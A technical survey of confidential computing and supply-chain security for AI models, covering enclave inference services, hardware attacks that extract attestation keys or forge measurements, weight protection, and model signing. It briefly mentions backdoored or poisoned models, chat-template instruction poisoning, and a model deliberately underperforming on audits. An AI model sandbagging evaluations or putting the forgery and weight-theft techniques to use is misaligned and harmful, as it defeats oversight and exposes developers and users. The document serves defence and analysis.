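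Google announced its own service in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs ordinary processing in AMD enclaves and the models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google says its hardened TPU platform offers protection comparable to a typical enclave's. The user's device checks the first server, and Google's internal systems check the servers behind it against Google's own reference values.

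Google publishes hashes of the server software, which can show that a program has changed but not what it does. It gave NCC Group (2025) the source code of the server that receives requests. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify because nobody outside the company can inspect the software. Google planned a later release that would let experts examine the attestations.

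**Meta** falls between Apple and Google in its openness to researchers. It promises them the compiled software and the means to run it, but keeps the models and system prompts private. Meta expects to make some reference code open source, according to its guide for researchers, *WhatsApp Private Processing*. Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe.

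Trail of Bits blames gaps in how Meta built and deployed the system, not a fundamental flaw in enclaves. For example:

- The server loaded a settings file after taking its measurements. A malicious employee could have used the file to load code that copied users' messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid.
- The measurements left out a description of the machine's hardware. A hypervisor could have invented a device with permission to read the enclave's memory.
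- The app believed the firmware version in the attestation instead of checking AMD's certificate, so a compromised chip could have lied about its version.
- The attestation contained no random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch, partly fixed four and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. The audit is good evidence that outside inspection works. It also suggests that an operator's own description of its enclaves is worth little until someone has tried to break them, since each of these servers would have passed its attestation check.

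**Anthropic** differs in wanting to protect its model weights as well as its users' data. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design with a small loader program between the chips and the rest of the server. Only the loader handles decrypted weights and prompts, and it runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an internal system has signed. The rest of the server's software, which is much larger, can change often without putting the data at risk.

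This smaller program should be easier to audit than a whole operating system. But the loader's separate virtual machine relies on the hypervisor for isolation, and Anthropic said it would depend on its cloud providers for the security of the hypervisor and the building. Users would therefore have to trust more people than they would with Apple's design. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to a product.

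### What enclaves cost in speed

Enclaves now slow large models by only a few per cent when engineers configure the software well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured the H100 in the first row below. The other figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which tested a server with Intel TDX and eight Nvidia B200s. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

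| Hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Inference | 4–8% |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Up to 32 requests at once, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
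| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight B200s | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells this kind of service, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But their method is sound, because they ran each test twice on the same machine, changing only the confidential setting, and published the bad results along with the good ones.

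The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from communication, including the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so encryption should add about 2.2 milliseconds per round. The measured time rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8, and throughput fell by a third.

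The remedy is to record a sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. Doing this for all 181 commands in a round cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in an artificial test. Larger batches of requests also help, because the fixed delay then makes up less of each round. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that the penalty on Nvidia's H200 was high for small batches and short prompts and fell as they grew.

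The 34–39% loss had another cause. The standard software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that hands the copying to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss.

With several GPUs, the encrypted links between them have more effect on speed. Encryption reduced the links' capacity by 11–18% in direct tests. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the slowdown is proportionally largest for short answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the loss and kept 94% of the speed. Loading weights is also much slower in confidential mode, but a server loads them only when it starts. In one test, the loading rate was 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about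 half a minute to load instead of two seconds.

Operators also have to plan for peak load. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable throughput gap between confidential and non-confidential modes, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

The effect on training is the least certain. A loss of 10–13% would add roughly 11 to 15 days to a 100-day run, which a developer might accept for an especially dangerous model. But the 10–13% figure comes from eight GPUs in one machine, while a large training run connects thousands of machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

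### RAND's case for protecting weights

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security for a model. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and should withstand attackers up to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the report strongly recommends enclaves for both levels, where they are available, on three conditions:

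- The enclave resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the enclave and stays there.
- Auditors have approved and signed the exact code inside, and have confirmed that it does not leak the weights.

Disk encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them to run it. An enclave reduces the number of people and programs that can copy the weights at that point. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might want no direct access to the weights, from the start of training onwards.

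Current practice is well behind RAND's conditions. Apple, Google and Meta run large models for the public in enclaves, but mainly to hide prompts from the operator rather than to hide weights from their developer. Anthropic's design is meant to protect weights, but it leaves physical security to the cloud provider, which falls short of RAND's first condition. Even in confidential mode, Nvidia's H100s do not encrypt GPU memory.

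Keeping the key inside the enclave is also awkward, because a virtual machine of this kind often has no permanent storage that only it can read, so the key would vanish on restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, which makes a power failure a serious problem. The condition on code is the closest to being met, since Anthropic's loader already accepts only reviewed and signed programs.

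Training leaves the largest gap. If a developer trains a model outside an enclave, unencrypted copies of the weights exist before the finished model is moved into one. The developer can destroy those copies, but someone may already have stolen one. Training inside an enclave would avoid this, but none of these studies has measured the overhead at full scale.

Commercial demand for privacy may do more to close the gap than RAND's recommendations. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services by mid-2027. A developer that builds one for its users' prompts could use the same enclaves for its weights, and a thief would then have to defeat the protections around both. Anthropic has considered limiting how fast data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights. At one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte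 would take more than 11 days, even if the attacker had broken into the enclave.

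## 2018 to 2026: laboratory attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken the server enclaves of Intel and AMD in the laboratory, some of them several times. A few attacks require brief physical access to the server and a cheap circuit board. Others require only control of the server's software. A cloud company already has that control, and chipmakers designed enclaves to withstand it.

### Foreshadow and the value of an attestation key

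In August 2018, three years after Intel introduced SGX, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, one of the most damaging early attacks on SGX enclaves. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small and very fast memory. *Foreshadow* showed that an attacker could use these traces to read an enclave's secrets without special equipment or a mistake in the enclave's own code. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's own enclaves, including a key that signs attestations, which they used to forge attestations. Intel said hardware changes would begin with its next generation of server processors, according to the online encyclopedia WordDisk.

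A stolen attestation key does more harm than most other stolen secrets, such as the data key for one weight file, which lets a thief read only that file. With an attestation key, the thief can certify that any computer is a genuine enclave running approved software. A key-management service that checks the forged statement will accept it and send the thief's machine the data keys for one model after another. Users' devices will accept the same kind of statement and send prompts to a fake server. The real enclaves keep working normally, so their owner has no reason to suspect anything.

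The thief may not need physical access to the victim's servers. If a verifier accepts any genuine chip with current firmware, a key from a second-hand server works as well as one from a guarded data centre. The thief still has to reach the key-management service or divert users' connections, so logins and network controls remain useful, though less so against a malicious cloud host, which already controls much of the network.

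### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Encrypted data travels between the processor and the memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. An attacker can tap the bus with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Lee, Jung and colleagues did this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). They could not read the data, but the addresses were unencrypted and revealed which parts of memory a program was using. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such equipment. They built their own interposer and assembled the rest from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

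The newer attacks exploit a weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can tell when a value repeats. An attacker who knows some of the values an enclave writes can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and use it to decode other ciphertexts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that used this type of leak to recover the inputs of neural networks in enclaves.

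*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that SGX on consumer chips resisted this because it encrypted data differently on each write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped that protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Three attacks on enclaves appeared within a month of each other in autumn 2025. All three required control of the server's software and physical access to install an interposer. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

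| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel: out of scope, though a stronger memory mode helps. AMD: no fix planned |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |

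Battering RAM redirects memory traffic, while the other two attacks only observe it. It followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which a memory module misreported its size so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says the underlying hardware is still exposed. Battering RAM got past the start-up checks because its interposer began redirecting addresses only after they had finished. According to SecurityWeek, it does not work on DDR5.

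The forum analysis *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers got a signing key in less than 45 minutes. They then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in enclaves, and the network sent them the seed from which it derives its keys. An AI developer's key-management service would also send secrets to a false machine if it relied on attestation alone.

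TEE.fail extended the attack to current hardware. Chuang and colleagues took Intel's certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date, and could then sign attestations for SGX and TDX on computers with no protection. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but not from someone with access to the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in one of these AMD enclaves. They did not report taking AMD's attestation key.

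### A borrowed GPU attestation

TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads with no enclave protection. The attacker presented a valid attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, without stealing a key from the GPU or breaking its encryption.

This worked because a GPU's attestation proves only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The user relies on software in the processor's enclave to confirm that this GPU is the one handling the prompt. Once the attacker could forge the processor's attestation, they could replace that software with their own and have it pass along a report from any GPU. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Nvidia acknowledged the findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in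 Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

There is much less evidence that the GPU enclave itself can be broken, so for now the processor beside it looks like the easier target. *PAGE404* (2026) found leaks between customers sharing an Nvidia Grace Hopper chip, which can divide its GPU into partitions. The leaks were a failure of the isolation between partitions, not of confidential mode. The paper's reviewers wrote that it would have been stronger if it had recovered a language model's inputs or outputs.

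### DDRop and the return of old data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that makes a memory module ignore selected writes. The module keeps the old data, and the processor later reads it as current. The old data decrypts without error because it was properly encrypted when the processor wrote it. Server enclaves do not check that memory holds the latest value written to it, a property called freshness.

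The parts for the DDRop attack cost $159, excluding labour and research. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the board and can do the rest remotely. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to alter the contents of DDR5 memory rather than just read them.

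The researchers had their greatest success against Intel TDX. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. They also started their own malicious virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of legitimate software. The Intel chip then signed the false measurement with its real key. This works without stealing an attestation key, so changing the key would not stop it.

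### Attacks that need only software

AMD's enclaves were also vulnerable to attackers without physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers published Fabricked, an attack that interferes with how the processor routes data internally during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestations, with a 100% success rate.

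*Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same internal routing. When the security processor sets up the table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, its writes go to a device that the attacker controls. The processor's own checks still pass, but the real memory is left unprotected. The malicious host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

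A third attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data left in the processor's cache, as Foreshadow does. This data includes the state of SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) notes that Skyfall exposes data, while Mior also lets an attacker change it.

Shen and Qin attacked the secret from which AMD derives its attestation keys. The chip hashes this secret repeatedly and stops sooner for newer firmware. Older firmware therefore receives a value further along the chain and cannot reverse the hashes to obtain a newer key. On Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, the researchers recovered the starting secret using software alone. They could then compute the key for any firmware version, so a machine running vulnerable firmware could pass as fully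 updated.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw that it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD tied keys to firmware versions so that flaws in old firmware could not undermine trust in new firmware, and a host can still load the old version. Customers who rely on Milan chips can do little except refuse to accept them.

Other leaks are harder to classify. In TDXRay, a malicious host infers secrets by watching which parts of memory a program uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) both make software developers responsible for the remedy, which is to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries already do this, but it would probably be much harder for a language model server, which looks up a table entry for every word fragment the user types.

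### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD say that attacks with an interposer fall outside their threat model, the attackers a product should withstand. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 publication in which it said that its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no integrity, against someone with physical access. It therefore declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it keeps to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

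The companies disclosed these limits in advance. Their chips still block many attackers, such as an administrator who fully controls the software but has no physical access to the servers. But customers buy enclaves largely to avoid trusting the cloud provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians who replace the memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also list contractors, people who handle servers during shipping, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. These threats matter especially for model weights, because states are among the most likely thieves and because RAND recommends protecting the most valuable models with enclaves that resist physical attack. The Intel and AMD servers in these experiments do not resist such attacks.

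The limits of the vendors' threat models are also less strict than they sound. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a physical attack that AMD considers outside its threat model. The dispute over these limits does not apply to Fabricked, Mior or Skyfall, where the attacker is the malicious host that SEV-SNP is meant to protect against.

### How well the remedies work

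Locked racks, cameras and inspections of incoming hardware make it harder to install an interposer. These measures are most useful to a model owner who trusts the data centre's operator but worries about individual employees or intruders. They offer little protection from the operator itself, and none from a forged attestation made elsewhere.

To block such forgeries, a verifier can require evidence of where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a chip belongs to a recognised cloud, while others are moving to a list of approved chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes having the organisation that manages a machine vouch for it, and Intel suggests that owners use the platform certificates they hold to identify their machines. An AI developer with a few thousand known servers could adopt a list fairly easily. A key stolen from a second-hand machine would then be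 useless, because that machine's chip would not be on the list.

However, this means that a user who chose an enclave to avoid relying on a cloud company's honesty has to rely on the company's statement that nobody has tampered with the server. Apple's two independent roots of trust help only if both attestations come from the same machine, as the borrowed Nvidia attestation shows.

The connection must also end at the right machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues studied connections that combine TLS with attestation, as Meta's Private Processing does. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and that none prevented an attack in which the user's device checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Adding a location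 to the attestation would probably not solve this unless the protocol also ties that location to the connection.

Chipmakers can revoke a stolen attestation key, but this helps only if somebody knows about the theft and verifiers check for revocations. A passive interposer leaves no trace in the server's logs, and TEE.fail extracted its key from a machine in good standing. Revocation is also slow in practice. After a round of SGX flaws in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months. Revoking keys is worthwhile after a known theft, but it cannot be the main defence.

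Memory integrity checks come closest to fixing the cause. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode attaches a short tag to each block of memory, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It would also have prevented DDRop from switching another customer's machine into debug mode. But the researchers could still forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine, because a dropped write leaves the old data and its matching tag in place. Tags also do not stop an attacker from recognising repeated ciphertexts.

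A full repair needs encryption that changes with every write and a check that memory has not been replaced with an older copy, both at the scale of a modern server. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not deliver this as an update to existing processors. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these are a separate product line from the processors in cloud servers. Until new server hardware arrives, the most practical defence is to release weights only to machines on an approved list, in buildings that the model's owner has reason to trust.

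Post-quantum algorithms do not repair any of these failures. An ML-DSA attestation key would resist a quantum computer, but an attacker who copies the private key from memory could still produce valid signatures. TEE.fail used a dictionary specific to elliptic-curve signing, so an attacker would have to develop a new one for ML-DSA, but the key would sit in the same memory under the same repetitive encryption. In DDRop, the chip signs a false measurement with a key that nobody has stolen, so a stronger signature algorithm would not prevent the attack.

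## 2019 to 2026: signed models and records of their origin

An attestation can contain a model's hash, but the hash is useful only to someone who knows which model it belongs to. The people who made or tested the model must supply that information in a form nobody else can forge. AI developers have borrowed most of their tools for this from ordinary software.

### From software packages to models

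In 2019 attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, and early the next year they added malicious code to an update while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and thousands of customers installed it. Customers could use the signature to check that SolarWinds had released the file, but not whether anyone had tampered with it during the build.

In-toto, a tool that academic researchers presented in 2019, records the steps in making a piece of software. The project's owner signs a plan that, according to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), names who may perform each step. Whoever performs a step signs a statement with the hashes of its input and output files. A checker can then confirm that each step started with the files the previous one produced.

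SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), released in 2021, sets out what a record of a build should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of all the components. Sigstore, also released in 2021, gives developers a new key for each signature, ties the key to an ordinary login and records the signing in a public log, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years.

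In October 2023, Google (2023) argued for using SLSA and Sigstore on machine-learning models. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer then built a signing tool with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool on 4 April 2025. Its file format became the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover all the files in a model without developers having to repackage them.

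### Signing a model in three files

Suppose a developer releases a small model in three files. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 14 gigabytes of weights | 9f2c…41 |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into tokens | 03be…d7 |
| chat_template.jinja | Layout for combining instructions with the user's message | c8a1…5e |

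With Sigstore, signing goes like this:

1. The signing tool hashes each file and lists the names and hashes.
2. It generates a new key pair, and the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the list and discards the private key.
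4. It sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of what it signed to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. The tool saves the list, signature, certificate and proof in one small file, which the developer publishes beside the model.

Before loading the model, a user runs the tool again and specifies whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the tool would accept a valid signature from anyone. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the log proof, then hashes the three files and compares them with the list. hsiangjenli describes this order in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*. A forged list fails before the tool hashes the weights. At a gigabyte per second, hashing takes about 14 seconds for this model, or 17 minutes for a terabyte. If any hash differs, the user should not load the model.

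Even the smallest files in a model bundle need protection, because someone who edits the chat template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files, which developers often leave unsigned or change after signing. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack.

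Rekor arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the trees in SLH-DSA, and regularly signs the root in a statement called a checkpoint. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Outside organisations called witnesses can check that each new checkpoint keeps all the old entries, then add their own signatures. This makes it hard for a log's operator to show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else.

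A transparency log cannot stop a thief from using a developer's identity to sign files, but it leaves evidence of the theft. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes software that alerts publishers to new entries under their identity, though publishers have to run it and read the alerts.

### How many models are signed

Hardly anyone signed models before these tools existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where developers can sign each change they upload. About 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes in 2023 (0.06%) were signed, and Hugging Face's own check accepted only 296 of those. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) had earlier found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories.

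Both counts predate OMS, so they are a baseline, not an estimate of today's rate. Signing a change is also weaker than signing a model, because a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes.

Requiring signatures seems to increase signing more than major attacks do. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Schorlemmer and colleagues studied several registries and found that none had a discernible rise in signing after the SolarWinds attack. The main obstacle was getting people to start signing. Where signing was voluntary, an item was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier one from the same package did.

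Some model sites now sign models by default. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's Kaggle in which the site signed each model automatically under the uploader's account. The uploader doesn't have to do anything, but an attacker who took over the site could sign a doctored model under anyone's name.

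A signature is also useless unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step when servers download models.

### Records of data and training

A provenance record covers the steps before the developer signs the finished files. For a training run, it would list the hash of the finished model alongside the identity of the system that ran the training, the code and settings, and the hash of each dataset. A dataset's own record would list its sources. Each record's output hash appears as an input in the next, so an investigator can trace the links in either direction. If a curator finds poisoned pages in a dataset, they can use the dataset's hash to find every model whose record includes it.

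An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, earlier models and software that went into a model. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif objects that the common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. Signing the inventory would at least prove who wrote it. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean notes that model signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use in-toto's format for signed statements, so the same tools could handle all of them.

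Most published models lack the basic information needed for a record of their origin. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% had labels naming their training datasets and 29.6% had labels naming the model they were built from, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Uploaders add these labels themselves. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of its signing tool, left datasets and provenance for later.

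Checking a training record by repeating the run would take about as much computation as the original training. Quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, takes little enough computation to repeat. Many people run quantised models on their own computers, and someone other than the original developer usually made the quantised file. The developer's signature does not match this new file. Its maker can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest maker could sign a backdoored copy just as validly.

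A checker can verify a quantised model by repeating the quantisation from the signed original and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything a checker would need, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

They then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could reproduce none of the 4-bit files in the most common format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly. One was whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations, which changes the rounding. A single compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so better record-keeping could probably solve most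 of this problem.

### Linking a running model to an evaluated one

Testers can sign a result that includes the hash of the model they examined, and an enclave can attest to the hash of the model it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the user is talking to the model that took the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that makes this comparison automatically:

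1. The developer can have an enclave quantise the model. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the original and smaller versions.
2. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test. It then publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code.
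3. Another enclave fetches those records before serving users. It hashes the model that the developer loads and stops if the hash is wrong. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score.

The design hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. It was very slow because these enclaves had to run the model on an ordinary processor. Accuracy in the table means accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

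| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio between the last two rows.) Most of the gap came from the processor, since the enclave reduced speed by only a tenth. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPU enclaves. Others have measured losses of a few per cent on recent GPUs, which suggests that the overhead could be much smaller.

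The optional first step lets a developer audit the small version and serve the large one, on the assumption that they behave alike. In these tests their accuracy differed by more than seven points, so an audit of the small version is imperfect evidence of how the large one behaves.

Someone with a stolen attestation key could also defeat the scheme by forging a passing score for a model that was never tested. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers so that users can choose which to trust. But every extra enclave would hold the model's weights and the test questions, so breaking any one would expose both.

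The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses attestation to protect the developer instead of the user. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange much like the key release in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with a key broker in place of the key-management service. The broker first sends the machine a random, single-use challenge, and it can require an attestation from the GPU as well as the processor. The developer can withdraw access later, but this does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

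According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has tried the exchange on real hardware, including an Nvidia H100 and servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software applies its own rules correctly, but a developer would have to test the actual hardware before trusting it with valuable weights. OPAQUE acknowledges that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine attestation from one signed with a key that an attacker extracted from a chip.

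### A valid signature on a bad model

A valid signature proves where a model came from, but not that its training data was clean or that the model is safe. A model will pass every check in the three-file example even if its developer unknowingly trained it on a poisoned copy of Wikipedia, or an employee planted a backdoor before the signing tool ran. A provenance record would identify the dataset and the training system, which helps an investigator only after somebody suspects a problem.

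An attested audit adds evidence about a model's behaviour, but only the behaviour the test measured. In one test in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the model in the enclave gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases. The attestation would have been just as valid if the rate had been 90%. A model might also behave well on the test questions and badly on others, or deliberately underperform. Users still have to judge whether the test and the score are good enough.

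### If P-256 breaks

Sigstore uses P-256 signatures and SHA-256 hashes by default almost everywhere, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). Sigstore's designers fixed these algorithms deliberately, because some web token software had let each token specify its own algorithm, and attackers could forge tokens by setting it to "none". Sigstore now has a list of approved algorithm combinations, and operators configure which ones to accept. Trail of Bits has also written ML-DSA code to show that the new design can accommodate it.

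A quantum computer could recover several different private keys in this system. A Sigstore developer who posts as Hayden-IO, in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, works through the consequences:

| Private key recovered | What the attacker could do | Visible in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary key for one model | Sign other files with it | Yes |
| Identity provider's key | Get a real certificate in someone else's name | Yes |
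| Fulcio's key | Forge a certificate for anyone | Yes |
| Rekor's key | Forge proof of a log entry | No |

Anyone who uses the first three keys must still add an entry to the log before users will accept the signature. An attacker with Rekor's key could show a victim a false version of the log and hide the other forgeries there. Rekor's key is therefore the most urgent to replace.

The log can also solve the problem of backdated signatures. Suppose Rekor recorded the three-file model in 2026 and quantum computers can forge P-256 signatures in 2034. The signature alone would then prove nothing, but the log's root hash depends on every entry. To insert a false entry among those from 2026, a forger would have to find different contents with the same root hash, which is impractical even with a quantum computer.

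The user must still know which root hash is genuine. Today's checkpoints carry elliptic-curve signatures, which the forger could fake, so Rekor must sign a checkpoint with ML-DSA before that becomes possible. That one signature protects every earlier entry, including those made before Rekor adopted ML-DSA. Hayden-IO proposes that users then accept older types of signature up to a certain entry number and require post-quantum ones after it. A forger who added an entry in 2034 would get a number past the limit, so users would reject a forged signature of an older type.

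The limit must be in place before the first forgery, and a spy agency might keep its first forgeries secret. Publishers who monitor the log could still notice an entry they did not make. Signatures are still much less exposed than recorded traffic, because the log can protect old ones retroactively if its operator acts in time. A model signed with a company's own key and never logged has no such protection, so its owner would have to sign it again.

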